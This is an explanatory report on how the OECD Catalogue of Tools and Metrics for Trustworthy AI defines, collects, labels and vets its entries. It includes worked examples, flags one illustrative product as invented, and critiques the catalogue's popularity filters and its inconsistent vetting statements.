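# How tools and metrics enter the OECD Catalogue for Trustworthy AI

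## What the catalogue is and what it counts as a tool

The OECD Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI is a public online collection of software, guidelines, standards, training material and measures meant to help people build and use artificial intelligence responsibly. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes it on OECD.AI, its website on AI policy. People can submit tools they have made or know of, and the OECD also collects some entries automatically. Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks*, counted 938 tools in the catalogue on 17 July 2025.

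### The OECD and its AI Principles

The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation based in Paris. It has 38 member countries and a formal process for bringing industry, trade unions and civil society into discussions among governments, according to *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), the nonprofit World Privacy Forum's study of AI governance tools. The OECD's permanent staff, the Secretariat, review submissions to the catalogue. OECD.AI opened in early 2020 and hosts the catalogue and much else, including the OECD's database of AI policies from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations.

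The word "trustworthy" in the catalogue's name refers to the OECD AI Principles, the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The OECD's member countries and five others adopted them in May 2019, and the G20 group of large economies endorsed them a month later. The OECD has since updated them, but the 2019 version appears in *Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2021), the report from which the catalogue grew. That version has five principles for AI itself. AI should benefit people and the planet. It should respect human rights, democratic values and fairness. People should be able to understand its outcomes and challenge them. It should be robust, secure and safe. Those who develop or operate it should be accountable for its working properly. Five further recommendations are for governments, on matters such as research investment and changes in the labour market.

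These principles are so broad that almost any sensible practice in AI development advances one of them. The OECD's definition of a tool is correspondingly broad.

### Technical, procedural and educational tools

The OECD defines a tool on its submission form as "an instrument, method or resource" that people can use to help put the OECD AI Principles into practice. On the overview page of its *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, it says more bluntly that the term covers "almost anything that helps make AI more trustworthy", from program code to employee workshops. The 2021 definition was slightly narrower, covering "instruments and structured methods" that others could reuse. The OECD has since dropped "structured" and added "resource", so the definition more easily fits datasets and voluntary charters, both of which now have entries.

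Both versions define a tool by its purpose. Something qualifies if somebody could use it to advance a principle, even without evidence that it succeeds.

The OECD sorts tools into three types. Technical tools deal with properties of the AI system itself, such as bias or vulnerability to attack, and include software, technical standards and validation methods. TrustEval, an American open-source toolkit that the OECD added on 10 November 2026, is typical. It evaluates generative models using test data it creates fresh for each run, and a second AI model judges each response. The results cover safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and truthfulness.

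Procedural tools set out how an organisation should do its work. They include guidelines, governance frameworks, risk management methods, codes of conduct, and collective agreements between employers and unions. One recent entry is a checklist for companies in Qatar that use AI with personal data. Its 13 points cover topics such as contracts with AI providers and automated decisions, and each cites the legal article it is based on. Certification schemes also count as tools. Papademas and colleagues found 24 trust or quality marks among the 938 entries.

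Educational tools build awareness or skills. Of twenty entries that the OECD uploaded between 12 October and 12 November 2026, thirteen are labelled technical, seven procedural and only one educational. The educational entry, TrustedMCP, is also labelled technical. It is an online directory that gives security grades, from A to D, to the connectors that AI agents use to reach outside tools and data. In 2021, the OECD's experts cited more obviously educational examples: Elements of AI, a free online course from Finland, and a Danish game that presents small businesses with dilemmas about data ethics. Papademas and colleagues also found that educational tools were the least common type in the whole catalogue.

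The count uses the OECD's own labels without recoding them, and those labels overlap. The 2021 report lists both "product development / lifecycle tools" and certification under the technical and the procedural headings. It also uses Negotia, a Norwegian system for governing AI in the workplace, as an example of both a procedural tool and an educational one.

### Metrics and use cases

A metric in the catalogue is a measure of some property that bears on trustworthiness, and the OECD notes that it often takes the form of a mathematical formula. The simplest example is accuracy, the share of a system's predictions that are correct. In April 2024 the OECD listed it with this formula:

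Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

True positives (TP) and true negatives (TN) are the cases the system classified correctly; false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN) are the cases it got wrong. Suppose 10 of 1,000 card payments are fraudulent and a system passes all 1,000 as honest. It catches no fraud, yet its accuracy is (0 + 990) / 1,000, or 99%. The OECD's remark that metrics "can ensure" that a system is fair, accurate or safe is therefore too strong. A formula measures one property, and somebody still has to decide whether that property matters in the case at hand.

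A use case is an account of someone's experience with a listed tool or metric. The OECD asks for a specific goal in a given context, such as using a transparency tool in fraud prevention or a bias-mitigation tool in disease detection. Each use case is linked to the tool's entry, so readers can find it there. Metrics also have use cases, and accuracy had 175 in April 2024. The OECD takes some of those from published research papers, so the total doesn't show how many people submitted accounts of their own experience.

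The OECD does not always keep these terms apart. On its form for submitting a metric, it says that a metric "aims to leverage a tool for trustworthy AI" towards a specific goal, such as fraud prevention or disease detection. This describes a use case, and the OECD later asks for "an overview of the use case" on the same form, so the wording appears to be left over from another form. The line between metrics and tools is also less clear than the definitions suggest, because the OECD lists benchmarks, which combine test material with a scoring method, among the tools. For example, the MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark, which grades how well language models withstand attempts to get round their safeguards, is listed as a technical tool.

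### The survey behind the 2021 report

In early 2020 the OECD set up a network of outside experts on AI, and one of its working groups worked on how to put the new principles into practice. The working group's three co-chairs came from the US State Department, Microsoft and IBM. Its members included officials, company staff, academics, trade unionists and people from standards bodies.

The group began with a survey in June 2020 that asked organisations to submit initiatives already in use or being deployed, even if they were not complete. The organisations that replied had either worked on the initiative or knew it well from using or studying it. Of the 75 submissions, 51% came from the private sector, 13% from groups with several kinds of stakeholder, 11% from the technical community, 7% from the public sector and 18% from organisations classed as "other".

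Respondents could link a submission to more than one principle. They linked 61% of submissions to transparency and explainability and 60% to human-centred values and fairness, but only 29% to inclusive growth and sustainable development. The order was similar five years later. Papademas and colleagues found that transparency was the most common objective among the catalogue's tools, followed by fairness and robustness, and that very few tools dealt with AI's environmental impact.

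Each expert in the working group then received a random set of six to eight submissions. The experts rated each submission's relevance to the principles from "not so relevant" to "very relevant", and noted recurring strengths, weaknesses and gaps across the set. Nobody could review a use case from their own organisation. This rule mattered because many of the technical tools came from IBM, Google and Microsoft, which all had staff in the group. The experts completed 254 reviews, an average of 3.4 per submission.

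The group repeatedly found that the submissions were too different to compare. Some were toolkits or methods that other organisations could reuse. Others described a single application of AI, such as detecting disease, and a few only drew attention to a document. (The group called the single applications "use cases", an older sense of the term than the catalogue's.) The group decided to concentrate on the reusable tools and to design a common set of fields for describing them.

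### The fields of the framework

The result, which the OECD published in June 2021, is a framework with seven dimensions.

| Dimension | What it records | Examples of the options |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Name, link, short summary | Free text |
| Origin | Organisation, stakeholder group, country, date of first publication, contact address | Academia, private sector, trade union, civil society, public sector |
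| Categorisation | Type of approach and type of tool | Technical, process-related or educational; 18 narrower kinds, such as guidelines or technical standards |
| Scope | Technology platform, target users, policy area, region, people affected, stage in the AI system's life | Data scientists, HR managers; health, transport; design, deployment |
| Alignment with principles | Relevance to each international AI principle | A grade for each principle |
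| Potential for adoption | Maturity, updating, terms of use, resources and people needed | "Running code", "implemented in multiple projects"; subscription fee, open source |
| Implementation incentives | Expected benefits, enforcement mechanisms | Lower risk of system failure; ethics board, certification |

A public agency that wants a free risk management method for the design stage of a health project could narrow its search with four of these entries: type of tool, terms of use, life-cycle stage and policy area. The stakeholder group under "origin" would show whether a company, a university or a union produced the method. The current submission form keeps most of this structure, with headings for origin, scope, "adoptability" and implementation incentives.

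To show how the framework works, the group applied it to seven tools. Four came from the private sector, including LinkedIn's toolkit for measuring fairness in machine learning and an IBM toolkit for defending models against attack. Representatives of the organisations that created the tools chose the categories. The OECD acknowledges in a footnote that the ratings of how much money, data and expertise each tool needs are "subjective assessments" by the same organisations. All seven tools were meant to provide two or more benefits, most often a lower risk of AI system failure.

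The framework has a field for a tool's expected benefits but none for test results, error rates or independent evaluation that would show whether the tool delivers them. The only field that calls for a grade is about relevance, so a bias detector that works badly can still be graded highly relevant to fairness. This was deliberate, since the OECD states in the report that it built the framework to structure information so that people can compare tools across different settings, not to judge how good or complete any single tool is.

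Elsewhere the OECD claims more for the framework. Its blog post *What are the tools for implementing trustworthy AI?* says the framework helps practitioners determine which tool suits them and "how well it supports the OECD AI Principles". The first claim is fair, but the framework's fields cannot show how well a tool performs, and the same post repeats that the framework does not assess quality. The catalogue's overview page has a similar gap. It says that tools are hard to find and that it is "even more difficult to know which ones are the most effective", but a searchable database with common fields helps people find tools and does little to show which ones are effective.

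The working group planned one source of evaluative information. At a later stage, use cases would draw on individual users' experience to record a tool's strengths and weaknesses, the resources it actually required and the risks of using it.

Kaye and Dixon called the framework the first known multilateral one of its kind for AI governance tools, but proposed expanding it. Their additions include fields for a tool's validity and reliability, user ratings, and funding sources and commercial interests. Both critics belong to the OECD's own network of AI experts, so they know the project well.

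### Launch and partners

The OECD announced in the 2021 report that it would turn the framework into a public database. Kaye and Dixon cite database entries dated as early as February 2022. In March of that year, Business at OECD presented *Implementing the OECD AI Principles* (2022), a report with seven company case studies whose results also fed the database. Perset (2022), a member of the OECD Secretariat, gave the launch date in the slides *OECD & Trustworthy AI* as December 2022 or January 2023, still to be confirmed. The public catalogue launched in 2023.

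Perset's slides present the catalogue as joint work with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement and standards agency. The OECD's full list of partners is longer:

- NIST
- the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union
- the UK's Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques, in which government and industry present examples of companies checking their AI systems
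- the AI Standards Hub, also in the UK
- Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that five large technology companies founded in 2016
- the Institute for Future Initiatives at the University of Tokyo

The OECD also thanks a group from Duke University's Ethical Technology Practicum for their contributions.

The AI Standards Hub is the clearest example of what a partner contributes. According to Khullar's *AI Standards Hub makes its AI standards available on the OECD Catalogue*, the Hub supplies the published standards in its database that deal specifically with AI, but not drafts or standards on related subjects such as cybersecurity and software engineering.

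Three further partners represent outside interests at the OECD. Business at OECD (BIAC) represents companies, the Civil Society Information Society Advisory Council (CSISAC) represents civil society, and the Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC) represents organised labour. All three help with regular reviews of the catalogue, in which the OECD encourages organisations to update old entries and submit new ones.

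## How people and organisations submit entries

Anyone can propose an entry for the catalogue through an online form, with separate forms for tools, metrics and use cases. The submitter doesn't have to be the tool's creator, so a customer or an academic could submit a company's product. The OECD Secretariat reviews every submission before publication.

### The tool form

The submitter first describes the tool in at most 80 words. A separate field covers the tool's background and objectives. The submitter can also upload a picture or choose one from the OECD's library.

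The OECD then requires at least one link, which can lead to the tool's website, a repository on GitHub, GitLab or Hugging Face (sites where developers share code, AI models and data), or a workspace on Slack, a group messaging service. So a submitter can meet the requirement without linking to any code or technical documentation. Submitters can also link to the tool's software package and to any post about the tool on the OECD's AI blog.

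The submitter next fills in the categories, under headings mostly taken from the 2021 framework, and then the keywords. Finally, they must give an email address and state their relation to the tool.

The Secretariat can tell from that last answer whether a description comes from the seller, a user or somebody else, but readers of the catalogue may never see it. For example, the OECD's *Mozilla Open Source Audit Tooling (OAT) Project* entry has fields for the developing organisation, the type of tool and the stakeholder group, but none for who submitted it.

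### A worked example

Suppose a four-person company in Portugal sells LevelCheck, an invented product that tests recruitment software for bias. Its description might read:

> LevelCheck is an online service that tests recruitment software for bias. Customers upload the software's past decisions and choose a characteristic such as sex or age group. The service calculates the share of applicants shortlisted from each group and reports the gap between the highest and lowest shares. HR managers receive a short written report.

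That is 55 words, well within the limit. For the categories, the OECD's *Global Call for AI in Government*, a closely related form from 2026, spells out the options under the same headings. The company could fill them in like this:

| Field | LevelCheck's answer |
|---|---|
| Link | The company's website |
| Approach | Technical |
| Tool type (up to three) | Toolkit/software; technical validation |
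| Usage rights (up to three) | Fee-based |
| Objectives (up to three) | Fairness |
| Stakeholder group | Business |
| Country of origin | Portugal |
| Life-cycle stage (up to three) | Verify and validate; operate and monitor |
| Target users (up to three) | HR manager; data scientist |
| Readiness | Implemented in multiple projects |
| Expected benefits (up to three) | Reduction in risk of failure; responsible implementation |
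| Relation to the tool | Developer |

An employee who knows the product could complete an entry in an afternoon. Most of the answers are facts about the product, such as its price model and country. The company itself predicts the expected benefits, and two customers would be enough to justify the answer "implemented in multiple projects".

Suppose LevelCheck has a fault that makes it discard incomplete records. A customer's recruitment system has shortlisted 60 of 200 men (30%) and 30 of 150 women (20%), so LevelCheck should report a gap of ten percentage points. But the only incomplete records are those of 50 women whom the system rejected. Without them, LevelCheck counts 30 shortlisted women out of 100 (30%) and reports no gap, yet the fault would not change any answer in the table.

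Real entries resemble this one. Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance software, announced that the OECD had accepted several of its products, including its governance platform and its bias audits, which check whether companies comply with a New York City law. An entry can therefore describe a paid service as well as software. By contrast, the AI Bias Auditing Tool, which the OECD added on 4 November 2026, is a small program for beginners. It runs in Google's free online coding environment and measures the same kind of gap between groups as the invented LevelCheck.

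### What a submission needs, and what it doesn't

The OECD's forms imply that a submission must fit the definition of a tool, include a link (presumably a working one), and have a complete description. Neither the forms nor the overview page contains a formal list of admission criteria.

The OECD applies the first requirement generously. In June 2026 it added FlowMS, a system that uses AI to detect unusual water consumption in Amazon's buildings. FlowMS is an application of AI and does nothing obvious to make other AI systems more trustworthy, though it may well save water, and the OECD AI Principles say that AI should benefit the planet. The working group behind the 2021 framework had left out such single applications. Another entry from the same week is for Amazon Nova Premier, a general-purpose AI model. The entry is for the model itself, although the description is mainly about Amazon's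 safety evaluation, which other developers might learn from.

The form, like the 2021 framework behind it, requires no evidence that a tool works. The tool does not have to be finished either, since the government form includes "in development" as a readiness option. The OECD describes xsoft comply, a Korean record-keeping product it listed in October 2026, as early-stage. The OECD asks contributors, in its disclosures for the catalogue, to verify that what they submit is true and accurate, so the person who first checks an entry is often the one with the most to gain from a flattering one.

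The OECD's forms, overview page and disclosures don't give a scoring guide, acceptance rate, expected review time or appeal process. A company whose product the Secretariat rejects therefore has no published standard to cite if it disputes the decision.

The OECD published the twenty entries in its mid-November 2026 listing on only seven days, with five entries on 5 November and none between 19 October and 4 November. The Secretariat probably processes submissions in batches. Upload dates show when entries appeared, not when they were submitted, so it is impossible to calculate how long submitters wait.

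### How the metric and use-case forms differ

The form for metrics is shorter. Submitters can write a description of up to 1,000 words and include graphs and charts. They must again provide at least one link or reference, but the OECD accepts a metric's "main reference" in place of a website or repository, which suits a formula that exists only in a research paper.

Anyone submitting a use case must select the listed tool it illustrates. The limit is again 1,000 words, and the OECD recommends at least two or three full paragraphs, with charts, code or images where they help. It asks for the benefits and problems the user found, whether the submitter tried other tools for the same job, and how they compared. This last comparison is the closest the OECD comes, on any of the three forms, to asking how well a tool performs.

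The instructions on tone are also stricter for use cases, which should be neutral and objective, avoid promotional language, and not centre on the interests of one person or organisation. The tool form has no such instruction, although a company describing its own product has at least as much reason to advertise. Employees of a tool's maker can also write use cases for it. For example, IBM developed the examples in the use case attached to its own Factsheets tool.

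### Calls for submissions

The OECD's contribution page invites submissions with no deadline. The OECD also holds reviews with the business, civil society and trade union groups, which it calls "biannual", normally meaning twice a year.

Groups such as Business at OECD can collect much more about a tool than the catalogue's tool form does. In an early project for its 2022 report, Business at OECD chose seven company cases that together covered all five principles for AI systems. A professor at the business school INSEAD and a second researcher then asked each company the same sets of questions, including who used the tool, how it worked and what its limitations were. They learned, for example, that a tool from the insurer AXA for choosing a definition of fairness handled only classification problems, where a system sorts cases into groups, and did not yet cover systems that predict a number,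 such as a price. The catalogue's form has no field for limitations, so a submitter can leave out a restriction like this.

In 2026 the OECD also ran two special calls with deadlines. It launched the first on 17 February at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, together with the summit's organisers, Mozilla, the French AI company Mistral AI, the UK AI Security Institute and ROOST. The call sought open-source tools that "help assess, measure, and monitor AI safety, security, and trustworthiness", with a deadline of 31 March. The OECD and its partners promised to feature "selected tools" in the catalogue and promote them, but gave no selection criteria. *Turning AI ambition into action*, an OECD post from before the summit, described a planned focus on underrepresented regions and languages, but the published call was simply worldwide.

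The call had political backing. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), through which the OECD's members and other countries work together on AI, included it in the summary of its ministerial meeting that month (GPAI, 2026). Neither the call's page nor that summary gives the number of submissions or names the selected tools.

The second call, the OECD's *Global call for ‘Governing with Artificial Intelligence’*, concerned AI in government. The OECD asked for examples of governments using AI, policy initiatives and practical tools, and extended the deadline to 20 March 2026. Companies, universities and civil society groups could also take part if the public sector was closely involved in the work or public servants were among the main users.

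The OECD said that the "top tools" submitted to the call would go into the catalogue and the best examples and policies into its Policy Navigator, a separate database on the same website. It also planned a public repository on AI in government, which would feature selected submissions. In this call, a "use case" is a government's application of AI, not an account of using a listed tool.

The form for this call requires more information than the general one. Submitters must add a detailed description of up to 500 words and, as far as possible, include the tool's results and impacts. They must also say whether the public sector leads the initiative or is closely involved in it. By submitting, they give the OECD the right to publish, translate and adapt the material.

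On 20 August that year, the OECD added ALIA, Spain's public collection of language models for Spanish and the country's co-official languages, to the catalogue. The next day it added one entry for the training environment and another for the technical services of GovAI, the Australian government's AI platform for its own staff. All three entries fit the call, but they do not show whether they were submitted in response to it.

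The OECD does not appear to have a public call specifically for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). Its generative AI page listed none in May 2026, and submitters use the same form for generative AI tools as for any others. Even so, at least eleven of the twenty newest entries in mid-November 2026 dealt with generative models or AI agents.

The OECD (2026) opened another route on 28 May 2026, when it launched a new version of the reporting framework for the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative under which organisations report on how they manage AI risks. Organisations filling in a report can now refer to tools in the catalogue and contribute new ones. More than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new version, including Amazon and Salesforce. On 3 and 4 June the OECD uploaded at least nine entries, including the two Amazon systems described above and a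 Salesforce benchmark for AI agents that handle customer relations. The timing suggests that some of these came from the reports, although the OECD does not give their origin.

### Updating and removing entries

According to its overview page, the OECD removes any entry that nobody has updated for two years. The rule is sensible in a field where software goes out of date quickly, but it is hard to see in the catalogue.

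In November 2025, the entry for Mozilla's Open Source Audit Tooling project still began with the words "Over the coming year" and described three phases of future work. The page has no upload date, so it is not certain that the entry had passed the two-year limit, but the reviews had not caught its undated promise about "the coming year".

The entry for IBM's Factsheets, which help developers document AI models, has a clearer date. The OECD still had it online in March 2026 with a use case from 22 June 2023, two years and nine months earlier. Somebody may have since updated the tool's entry, which would satisfy the rule even if the use case did not change. The OECD does not define what counts as an update, so correcting a single word might be enough. Still, the two cases are a reason to doubt that old material disappears automatically after two years.

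Third-party submissions make the rule harder to apply. The person who submitted an entry may have lost interest, and the tool's maker may not know about the entry. Or each could assume that the other will use the "Modify this tool" link. A good tool could then be removed because nobody edited its entry, and a seller could keep a poor tool listed by updating its entry.

### Additions from UK partners

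Some entries come in bulk from partner organisations, which make the first selection themselves. Two British collections joined the catalogue this way in 2024.

The first is the Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques, which a unit of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology launched in June 2023. The UK government supplies the Portfolio's case studies to the catalogue. The OECD calls them "vetted" and "high-quality", but does not explain who vetted them or by what standard.

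The second is the AI Standards Hub's collection. Khullar, a research assistant at the Alan Turing Institute, wrote that the Hub would keep adding standards as they came out. The Hub's selection is easier to follow, because anyone can check whether a document is a published standard specifically about AI. A standard can qualify without improving the AI systems of organisations that follow it.

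## Automatic collection and the mix of commercial and open-source entries

The OECD collects software for the catalogue automatically from GitHub, so many entries never went through a submission form. The OECD says that most of the catalogue's technical tools are open-source projects from GitHub. Anyone may read, use and change the code of an open-source project.

### From GitHub to the catalogue

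The process has four steps:

1. A program asks GitHub for repositories (project folders) related to AI and classifies them. It does this through a REST API, a standard interface that lets one program request data from another over the web.
2. The OECD keeps only the most popular repositories, judged by their stars and forks. A star is a bookmark that any GitHub user can give a project. A fork is a user's own copy of the project, often for making changes.
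3. ChatGPT fills in some of the catalogue's categories, including the AI principles a tool serves, its purpose, its life-cycle stage and its target users.
4. A review of these labels follows, "to ensure data quality". The OECD does not explain who carries it out or how.

The OECD's overview page gives two different thresholds for the second step. The first is the 99th percentile for forks and stars, or the top 1% of repositories. Further down, the threshold is the 90th percentile "for each AI principle", or the top 10% of each group. If the program found 2,000 repositories, the first rule would keep 20 and the second 200.

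The two rules would also produce different mixes of topics. Suppose 1,200 of the 2,000 repositories deal with robustness, 600 with fairness, 150 with transparency and 50 with sustainability. Taking the top 10% of each group would add 120, 60, 15 and 5 repositories respectively. Taking the top 1% overall would add 20, all of which could deal with robustness and none with sustainability.

The OECD does not explain the discrepancy, and one of the figures may be out of date. It is also unclear whether the threshold applies to stars and forks separately or to the two combined. Under the per-principle rule, the OECD has to know which principle a repository belongs to before ranking it. ChatGPT's labels seem to come later, so the first, cruder classification probably determines which projects are ranked against each other.

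People search the catalogue by category, so ChatGPT's labels affect which tools they find. Engineers use "bias" to mean both a constant error in a sensor and unfair treatment of people, so ChatGPT could label a sensor-correction library as a fairness tool. A reviewer who only skimmed the labels might approve it. The OECD does not give an error rate for the labels.

### Why popularity is weak evidence of quality

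GitHub holds many abandoned experiments and student exercises, which an automatic filter has to remove. Popularity is a reasonable first criterion, because when a library has thousands of users, someone is more likely to have found and reported its faults.

Starring a project takes one click, and people can do it without ever having run the software. Some star projects to read later, or because a well-known company has just released them. Stars also accumulate, so a library that its makers abandoned years ago can outrank a better one released last month. Forking takes slightly more effort, but a student's copy for a class counts as much as a copy that a bank adapts for daily use.

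Specialised tools are at a particular disadvantage. A program that checks whether software for reading mammograms works equally well for women of different ethnic groups would be useful to perhaps a few hundred people in the world, so 60 stars would be a success. Under the OECD's filter, it would still compete with general fairness libraries that any data scientist might bookmark. The per-principle threshold doesn't help, because it groups tools by principle, such as fairness or robustness, and not by field, such as medicine or marketing.

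The makers of such a tool, or of one too new to have many stars, can still use the submission form. But they need to have heard of the catalogue to do so, whereas a popular project can be added without its developers doing anything.

### Metrics from Papers with Code

The OECD collected metrics from a different source, Papers with Code, a website that linked research papers to their code. The OECD retrieved papers on AI, identified the metrics they used and published those metrics with the papers as use cases. ChatGPT again supplied some of the labels, such as the relevant principle and the target sector. The OECD mentions a popularity threshold and a review of the labels for GitHub tools, but not for metrics.

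Meta, which owned Papers with Code, shut the site down in July 2025, and its address now leads to a page of trending papers on Hugging Face, according to Codesota's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026). The API that other programs used to read the database stopped responding the same month, according to Codesota's *The Papers with Code API, and what replaced it* (2026). Codesota promotes itself as a successor to the site, but Coursera, an online education company, also dates the closure to July 2025 and says the old data remain publicly available.

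The OECD could therefore keep using the old data, which would contain no metrics from later papers. Its overview page lists no replacement source. In June 2026 Niels, a member of Hugging Face's open-source team, wrote on a web forum that he was reviving Papers with Code, using AI agents to read the papers and checking the results himself. Unless the OECD has found another source, new metrics now enter the catalogue only when people submit them.

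### What the outside count covers

The best numbers on the catalogue's contents come from the 2025 count of 938 tools by Papademas and colleagues. Besides the shortage of environmental tools, they found few tools for explainability or digital security. The pattern varied somewhat by type:

| Type of tool | Most common objectives |
|---|---|
| Technical | Transparency, robustness, fairness |
| Procedural | Transparency, fairness, privacy |
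| Educational | Transparency, privacy, fairness, human agency and control |

Papademas and colleagues suggest that explainability and security tools are scarce because they are harder to build or a lower priority for developers. The way the OECD fills the catalogue could also produce this pattern. If security specialists star fewer projects than general developers do, a popularity filter will leave out their tools. And if ChatGPT tends to label tools "transparency" where a person would have chosen "explainability", the catalogue will undercount explainability tools. The two are easy to confuse because the 2019 OECD AI Principles treat them as a single principle, an ambiguity that Papademas and colleagues also mention.

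The paper adopts the OECD's labels and describes its results as "bounded by the repository's scope, inclusion criteria, and potential selection biases". Its figures are therefore a good guide to what is in the catalogue, but not to what developers around the world are building.

The study does not break the 938 tools down by licence, price or kind of provider, and the OECD does not appear to have published such a breakdown. The OECD says that most technical tools are open-source projects from GitHub, but it gives no figure, and the statement does not cover procedural or educational tools. The catalogue's commercial and open-source shares are therefore not established. The OECD could calculate them fairly easily, since its entries have a field for usage rights.

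### The front page in late August 2026

The 20 latest entries on the catalogue's front page in late August 2026 give some idea of the mix, though the sample is small. The OECD had uploaded them between 3 June and 27 August. The table sorts them using the OECD's descriptions and what the providers have published elsewhere. "Open" means the description calls the tool open or open-source.

| Provider | Open | Proprietary or restricted | Licence unclear | Total |
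|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company, alone or with partners | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Research institute | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Government | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Not identified | 2 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 12 | 20 |

The most useful result is that 12 of the 20 tools are classed as "unclear" because a reader cannot tell from their descriptions whether the code is open. These include a Colombian web application that rates how well an organisation governs its AI, and an American cloud platform for evaluating AI systems on private data. Either could be free or expensive.

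The latest entries are not a representative sample of the catalogue. Nine of them date from two days in June, and seven of those nine are the company entries in the table. A single large import from GitHub could fill the front page with open-source projects instead.

Companies can share their code despite the zeros in the table, since "commercial" describes who makes a tool and why, not what other people may do with its code. TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company, is connected to two entries from 3 June. One is Fuel iX, a platform that businesses use to build and run generative AI applications, which also powers TELUS's own customer support assistant (TELUS, 2025). The other is SegMate, an open-source toolkit for analysing satellite images that TELUS worked on with the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre. The table counts SegMate under the institute.

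Government tools can be closed as well. Australia's GovAI platform, which accounts for two of the 20 entries, is available only to the country's public service. Spain's ALIA language models are also publicly owned, but companies and researchers can build on them.

### Three entries that are hard to classify

Some of the June entries don't make clear exactly what the OECD has listed. The *Amazon Nova Premier* entry is named after a model that Amazon offers through its cloud service, but most of the text describes tests of whether the model could help somebody make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Amazon used three automated benchmarks and outside assessors, and concluded that the model stayed below its danger threshold. The description also mentions evaluations for offensive hacking and automated AI research, but gives no results for either. Another developer could reuse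 the benchmarks, but would have to look for them under the name of Amazon's model.

FlowMS, Amazon's software for spotting unusual water use, is even harder to classify. The OECD's *FlowMS* entry says it alerts Amazon's employees to possible leaks in the company's buildings, but doesn't indicate that anyone else can obtain it. *Amazon using AI to improve sustainability of its buildings*, an article in the trade magazine Chain Store Age, calls the company's tools of this kind proprietary. Catalogue readers can therefore learn that such a system exists but probably can't use it.

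The entry could also distort counts like the one by Papademas and colleagues. FlowMS has the tag "environment", so somebody counting environmental tools might group it with the AI Energy Score. Of the two, only the AI Energy Score, which deals with the environmental impact of AI itself, fills the gap that Papademas and colleagues found. According to its OECD entry, the test runs models on the same tasks and type of chip, measures the electricity the chip uses, and awards stars to the most efficient models.

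The AI Energy Score is also hard to label as commercial or open. Salesforce, a business software company, developed it with Hugging Face, Cohere and Carnegie Mellon University, and published ratings for 166 models at its launch, according to Salesforce's *AI Energy Score establishes a clear and trusted benchmark*. Anyone can read the ratings, but some of the organisations behind them also make AI models, so they have a commercial interest in how the test works.

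### Where the June entries may have come from

The OECD demonstrated the new version of its Hiroshima reporting framework on 2 June, one day before the burst of company entries began. Eight of the nine entries match tools or projects that four companies had already brought up in their earlier Hiroshima reports:

- FlowMS and the safety evaluation of Nova Premier, in Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025)
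- a scanner and guardrail for weaknesses in language models, and the bias-testing software AI Ethics for Fairness, in Fujitsu's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025)
- the AI Energy Score and a benchmark for customer-relations software, in Salesforce's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*
- SegMate and Fuel iX, in TELUS's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025)

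Two of the matches are loose. Salesforce wrote about an "LLM Benchmark for CRM", whereas the catalogue lists an "Agentic Benchmark for CRM", and TELUS only linked to pages on the Fuel iX website. The front page doesn't name a provider for the ninth entry, an "AI red team service" that attacks AI systems to expose their weaknesses.

So many matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, but neither the OECD nor the companies state that the entries came from the reports. The companies may have submitted their tools themselves once the new framework invited them to. They had not yet published reports under it, since the OECD lists no Hiroshima reports between 29 December 2025 and 2 October 2026. Most likely, somebody took the tools from the 2025 reports so that the catalogue would have examples for organisations filling in the new version of the framework.

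The OECD does not verify what companies write in their Hiroshima reports, so if the entries come from those reports, their descriptions began as unverified accounts by companies of their own work.

### Should the catalogue list paid products?

The best argument for listing paid products is that many organisations need them. A hospital without programmers can't do much with a code repository. It may want a supplier that installs the software, provides support and accepts responsibility under a contract. Some tools are also services by nature, such as Holistic AI's bias audits, where the customer pays for an outsider's work and judgement. A catalogue without paid products would give buyers a misleading picture of what is available.

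A listing also gives the seller free publicity, and closed products are harder to check than open ones. LevelCheck, the invented recruitment-testing service, wrongly discards incomplete records. If its code were public, any programmer could find the faulty line, but as a closed online service it would keep reporting equal treatment until a customer happened to recalculate the figures by hand. Open tools are also free to try, and people can adapt them to languages and laws that a vendor has no commercial reason to cover.

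The OECD and its partners made a similar case when they launched their 2026 call for open-source tools. The OECD said that many tools for assessing AI "are proprietary or require significant technical expertise", and compared the present with the early days of personal computing, when open-source antivirus software gave ordinary people the confidence to use their machines. The comparison is loose, because a virus scanner mostly looks for known harmful files, while judging whether medical advice is biased takes medical knowledge as well as software. Two of the partners, Mozilla and Mistral AI, release open software or models and stand to gain from a preference for openness.

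Open code is an advantage only if somebody reads it, and a neglected open-source library can be worse than a well-maintained paid product. The case for favouring open tools is therefore strongest where an open tool and a paid one do the same job and both are actively maintained. The OECD can reasonably list both kinds, but it should show the usage rights beside every description so that readers can tell whether a tool is free to use and open to inspection.

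## What the OECD checks and what its disclaimer means

The OECD has made four statements about whether anyone checks the catalogue's entries, and they don't obviously agree.

| Where the statement appears | Wording |
|---|---|
| OECD form for submitting a tool | A submission "will be vetted by the OECD before being published" |
| OECD overview page | The Secretariat "vets submissions to ensure accuracy and objectivity" |
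| Footer of the OECD catalogue pages | Tools and metrics are "not vetted or endorsed by the OECD or its member countries" |
| OECD disclosures | The OECD and its partners "do not independently verify" the accuracy of third-party information |

The footer also appears on the overview page, so a reader can find "vets" and "not vetted" on the same page.

### Screening, verification and testing

Much of the conflict comes from the word "vet", which can mean screening, verification or testing. Screening checks that an entry is complete and relevant, verification checks that its description of the tool is accurate, and testing checks that the tool works.

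LevelCheck, the invented recruitment-testing service that wrongly drops incomplete records, would pass screening because its entry has a link, a full description and a clear connection to fairness. If it really were a paid service with two customers, it would also pass verification, and only testing would reveal the fault.

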